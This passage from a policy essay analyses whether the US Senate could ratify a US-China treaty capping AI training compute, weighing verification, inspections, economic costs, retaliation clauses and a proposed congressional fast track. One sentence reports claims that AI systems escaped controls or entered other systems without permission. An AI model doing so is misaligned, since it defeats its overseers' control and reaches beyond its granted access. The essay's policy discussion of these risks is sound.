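6. Inspectors need a warrant from an American judge if an owner objects, and may not pass company secrets to other governments.
7. The United States can leave without first giving up its chips.

The draft meets the first condition for China. Both countries would have the same training limits and the same 120 days to move their chips, so the objection that blocked Kyoto in the Senate would not apply. Senators could still disagree about whether identical limits are equal, because the United States would lose more under them. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI. Scher and colleagues also expect that without global enforcement, a halt would last only a couple of years before a company elsewhere caught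 up, so the treatment of other countries matters nearly as much as the treatment of China.

The draft is weakest on the second condition. Scher and colleagues think finding a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips is probably easy. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, but they set the limit at 16. They estimate that chips with secure built-in monitoring are two to five years away. China could also veto a challenge inspection of its sites, because the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country rely on its own intelligence agencies.

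Changing the voting rule for inspections would give senators a different objection. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. China could no longer block an inspection alone, but neither could the United States, so other governments could send inspectors to American sites without US consent.

Democrats would care about verification too, since weak inspections are one of their objections to the Saudi nuclear deal. A condition that the limits take effect only after successful joint tests would probably win wide support, and the staged path could meet it.

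The draft fails the economic condition by its authors' own account, since they expect costs for industry and financial markets. How serious the harm would be depends on whether the comparison is with the present or with expected progress, because people would keep the AI services they have but lose the improvements they expected. As in 1997, senators could cite "serious harm" to oppose almost any limit without saying that they oppose limits.

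The draft also fails the last four conditions, at least in part. The Executive Council could amend the agreement without a vote in any legislature, so a President could change an American treaty with China's consent alone. The clause on force might hurt the agreement most in a Senate debate. Members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack that prevents the development of superintelligence, whether the target is a member or an outsider. If China disabled an American data centre on credible evidence, the United States would have agreed in advance not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but China could veto any finding against itself.

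Negotiators could drop or rewrite all of these clauses except the economic condition without changing the cap on training. The economic condition is different because the cap itself causes the cost.

### How far the Kyoto analogy holds

An AI agreement would differ from Kyoto in several ways that would help it. Kyoto set binding targets for dozens of industrialised countries, and the Senate also wanted commitments from developing countries, including poor ones that had caused little of the problem. AI is dominated by two countries, the United States and China, and the supply chain for chips is unusually narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines they require. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so each country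 has a strong reason to insist that the other take part.

Kyoto would have raised energy costs in every state, and coal miners, farmers and manufacturers across the country opposed it. A limit on AI training would first hurt a few AI developers, Nvidia and its suppliers, and investors. Concentrated losses usually lead to determined lobbying, but they also make it possible to compensate the losers or win them over, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFC producers.

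The AI companies' position is mixed, unlike coal's. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September that technology executives were urging the UN to act. The Associated Press found it unclear how much supervision the companies would accept. Casar told reporters that some people in the industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If that objection is sincere, a domestic law could turn some opponents of regulation into supporters of a treaty, though Nvidia would lose sales whether the law or the treaty came first.

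Harm from AI is also easier to see than harm from climate change was in 1997, when senators were weighing damage that might appear over decades. Sanders's office justifies the superintelligence bill by pointing to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that escaped controls or entered other systems without permission, MeriTalk reports. But these incidents are evidence of poor control, while the draft bill is meant to prevent human extinction, which nobody can observe in advance. A senator could accept every incident report and still conclude that better security was enough.

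Public opinion is more favourable than it was for Kyoto, but it gives only loose support to a ban. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 33 restrictive measures on data centres passed in the 2026 midterms, out of roughly 45 on local ballots. Voters mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A treaty that let existing data centres keep running would do little about any of these.

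The 1996 nuclear test ban is in some ways a closer precedent than Kyoto. It bound all members equally, it halted progress in a technology the United States led, and opponents doubted that inspectors could catch small violations. The main difference is that the United States had already stopped testing when the Senate voted, while its AI companies are still training models.

### The case against any AI treaty

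Some critics would reject an AI agreement even if it met every condition above. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that American leadership in AI does more for safety than treaties can. They say that governments will never agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, and that a limit on AI may also limit speech. They also argue that checking compliance would require access to models, data and code that companies will not give, and that authoritarian governments would either sign and cheat or stay out and overtake the United States.

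The objection about definitions is strong against broad statements of principle, which were its main target, but weaker against a numerical cap. Verification is the harder question. The objectors contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need rare and bulky materials, and say that training costs are falling fast. Scher and colleagues agree that costs are falling but draw the opposite conclusion, that governments should act while advanced training still needs thousands of specialised chips. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes the same case and adds that satellite images can reveal large data centres.

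The two sides differ mainly in how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent can accept an agreement that China might break, since even a delay would be valuable, while someone who thinks the risk negligible sees only the loss of the American lead. Few Republican senators have endorsed the first view. At the UN in September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Senator Steve Daines, a Republican, praised Trump's meeting with Xi but insisted that the United States must continue to lead in AI, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*.

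Democrats are moving the other way. The 17 senators who wrote to Trump before the summit, all Democrats, also asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). If the two parties' positions harden, the 11 Republican votes for a treaty will be hard to find unless Trump asks for them.

### Consent and delay

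The draft would make some research a crime, give foreign inspectors a say over private laboratories, and lock the country into an agreement that it could leave only by destroying or exporting its chips. A President should not be able to impose that without Congress's approval. A reader could find the clauses on model sharing and retaliation in a few hours, and a committee hearing would expose them. Negotiators who know that senators will read every line have a reason to leave such clauses out. Congressional approval would also produce the statute that makes the U.S. commitment credible to China.

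The argument against is mainly about delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If governments signed a cap of 10²⁴ operations and the Senate took 4.3 years to approve it, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, a training run at the cap would by then achieve what had needed about 10²⁶ operations at signing. Over the eight months that New START took, the computation needed would fall only by about half. The technical body could lower the cap later, but it could not undo training done in the meantime or recover chips that had been hidden.

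Delay also favours opponents of a limit. When the Senate postponed the Law of the Sea convention, ships kept sailing under the old rules. If it postponed a limit on AI training, companies would keep training, so 34 senators opposed to the limit could win by waiting. Defenders of the two-thirds rule can reply that urgency is the usual excuse for skipping Senate consent, and that a bad, hurried agreement could leave China permanently ahead.

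These arguments point to a fast vote that Congress has prepared for, because most of the delay in past cases came from presidents not submitting agreements and leaders not scheduling votes on them. Both houses approved the 1972 missile agreement only about four months after it was signed.

### A fast track for AI

Congress could pass a standing law on AI agreements before any talks succeed, modelled on the trade laws since 1974. It might work like this:

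1. The law sets the objectives, such as equal limits for China, tested verification, warrants for inspections and a normal right to withdraw.
2. The President notifies Congress when talks begin, and a small group from both parties receives classified briefings and attends as advisers.
3. The President publishes the text 30 days before signing and submits it with a draft implementing law within 30 days afterwards.
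4. Both houses vote within another 30 days, without amendments and with limited debate.
5. The authority expires after a few years unless Congress renews it.

Under this timetable Congress would vote within about 60 days of signature, and 51 senators would be enough. The law could also allow a temporary halt. Once the President certified that China had stopped training above an agreed size, American companies would have to stop too, for perhaps 120 days, and the halt would then end unless Congress had approved the full agreement. The halt would avoid the steel mills problem because Congress would have granted the power in advance, and extending it would still require Congress's approval. It would also let the two governments test whether they could detect violations.

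Such a law would be hard to pass because 41 senators could block it. Republicans will hold 44 seats in 2027, and they would be giving up their power to hold up an agreement while Democrats controlled the timetable. They might agree in exchange for strict objectives, or because a Republican President would conduct the first negotiations. Democrats would worry that the same procedure could be used to approve a weak deal that traded advanced chips for vague promises, so they would probably want the procedure to exclude changes to export controls.

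Even if Congress promised a vote on an agreement, China could not rely on that promise any more than Colombia could in 2008, because the President might not submit the agreement and either house could suspend the timetable.
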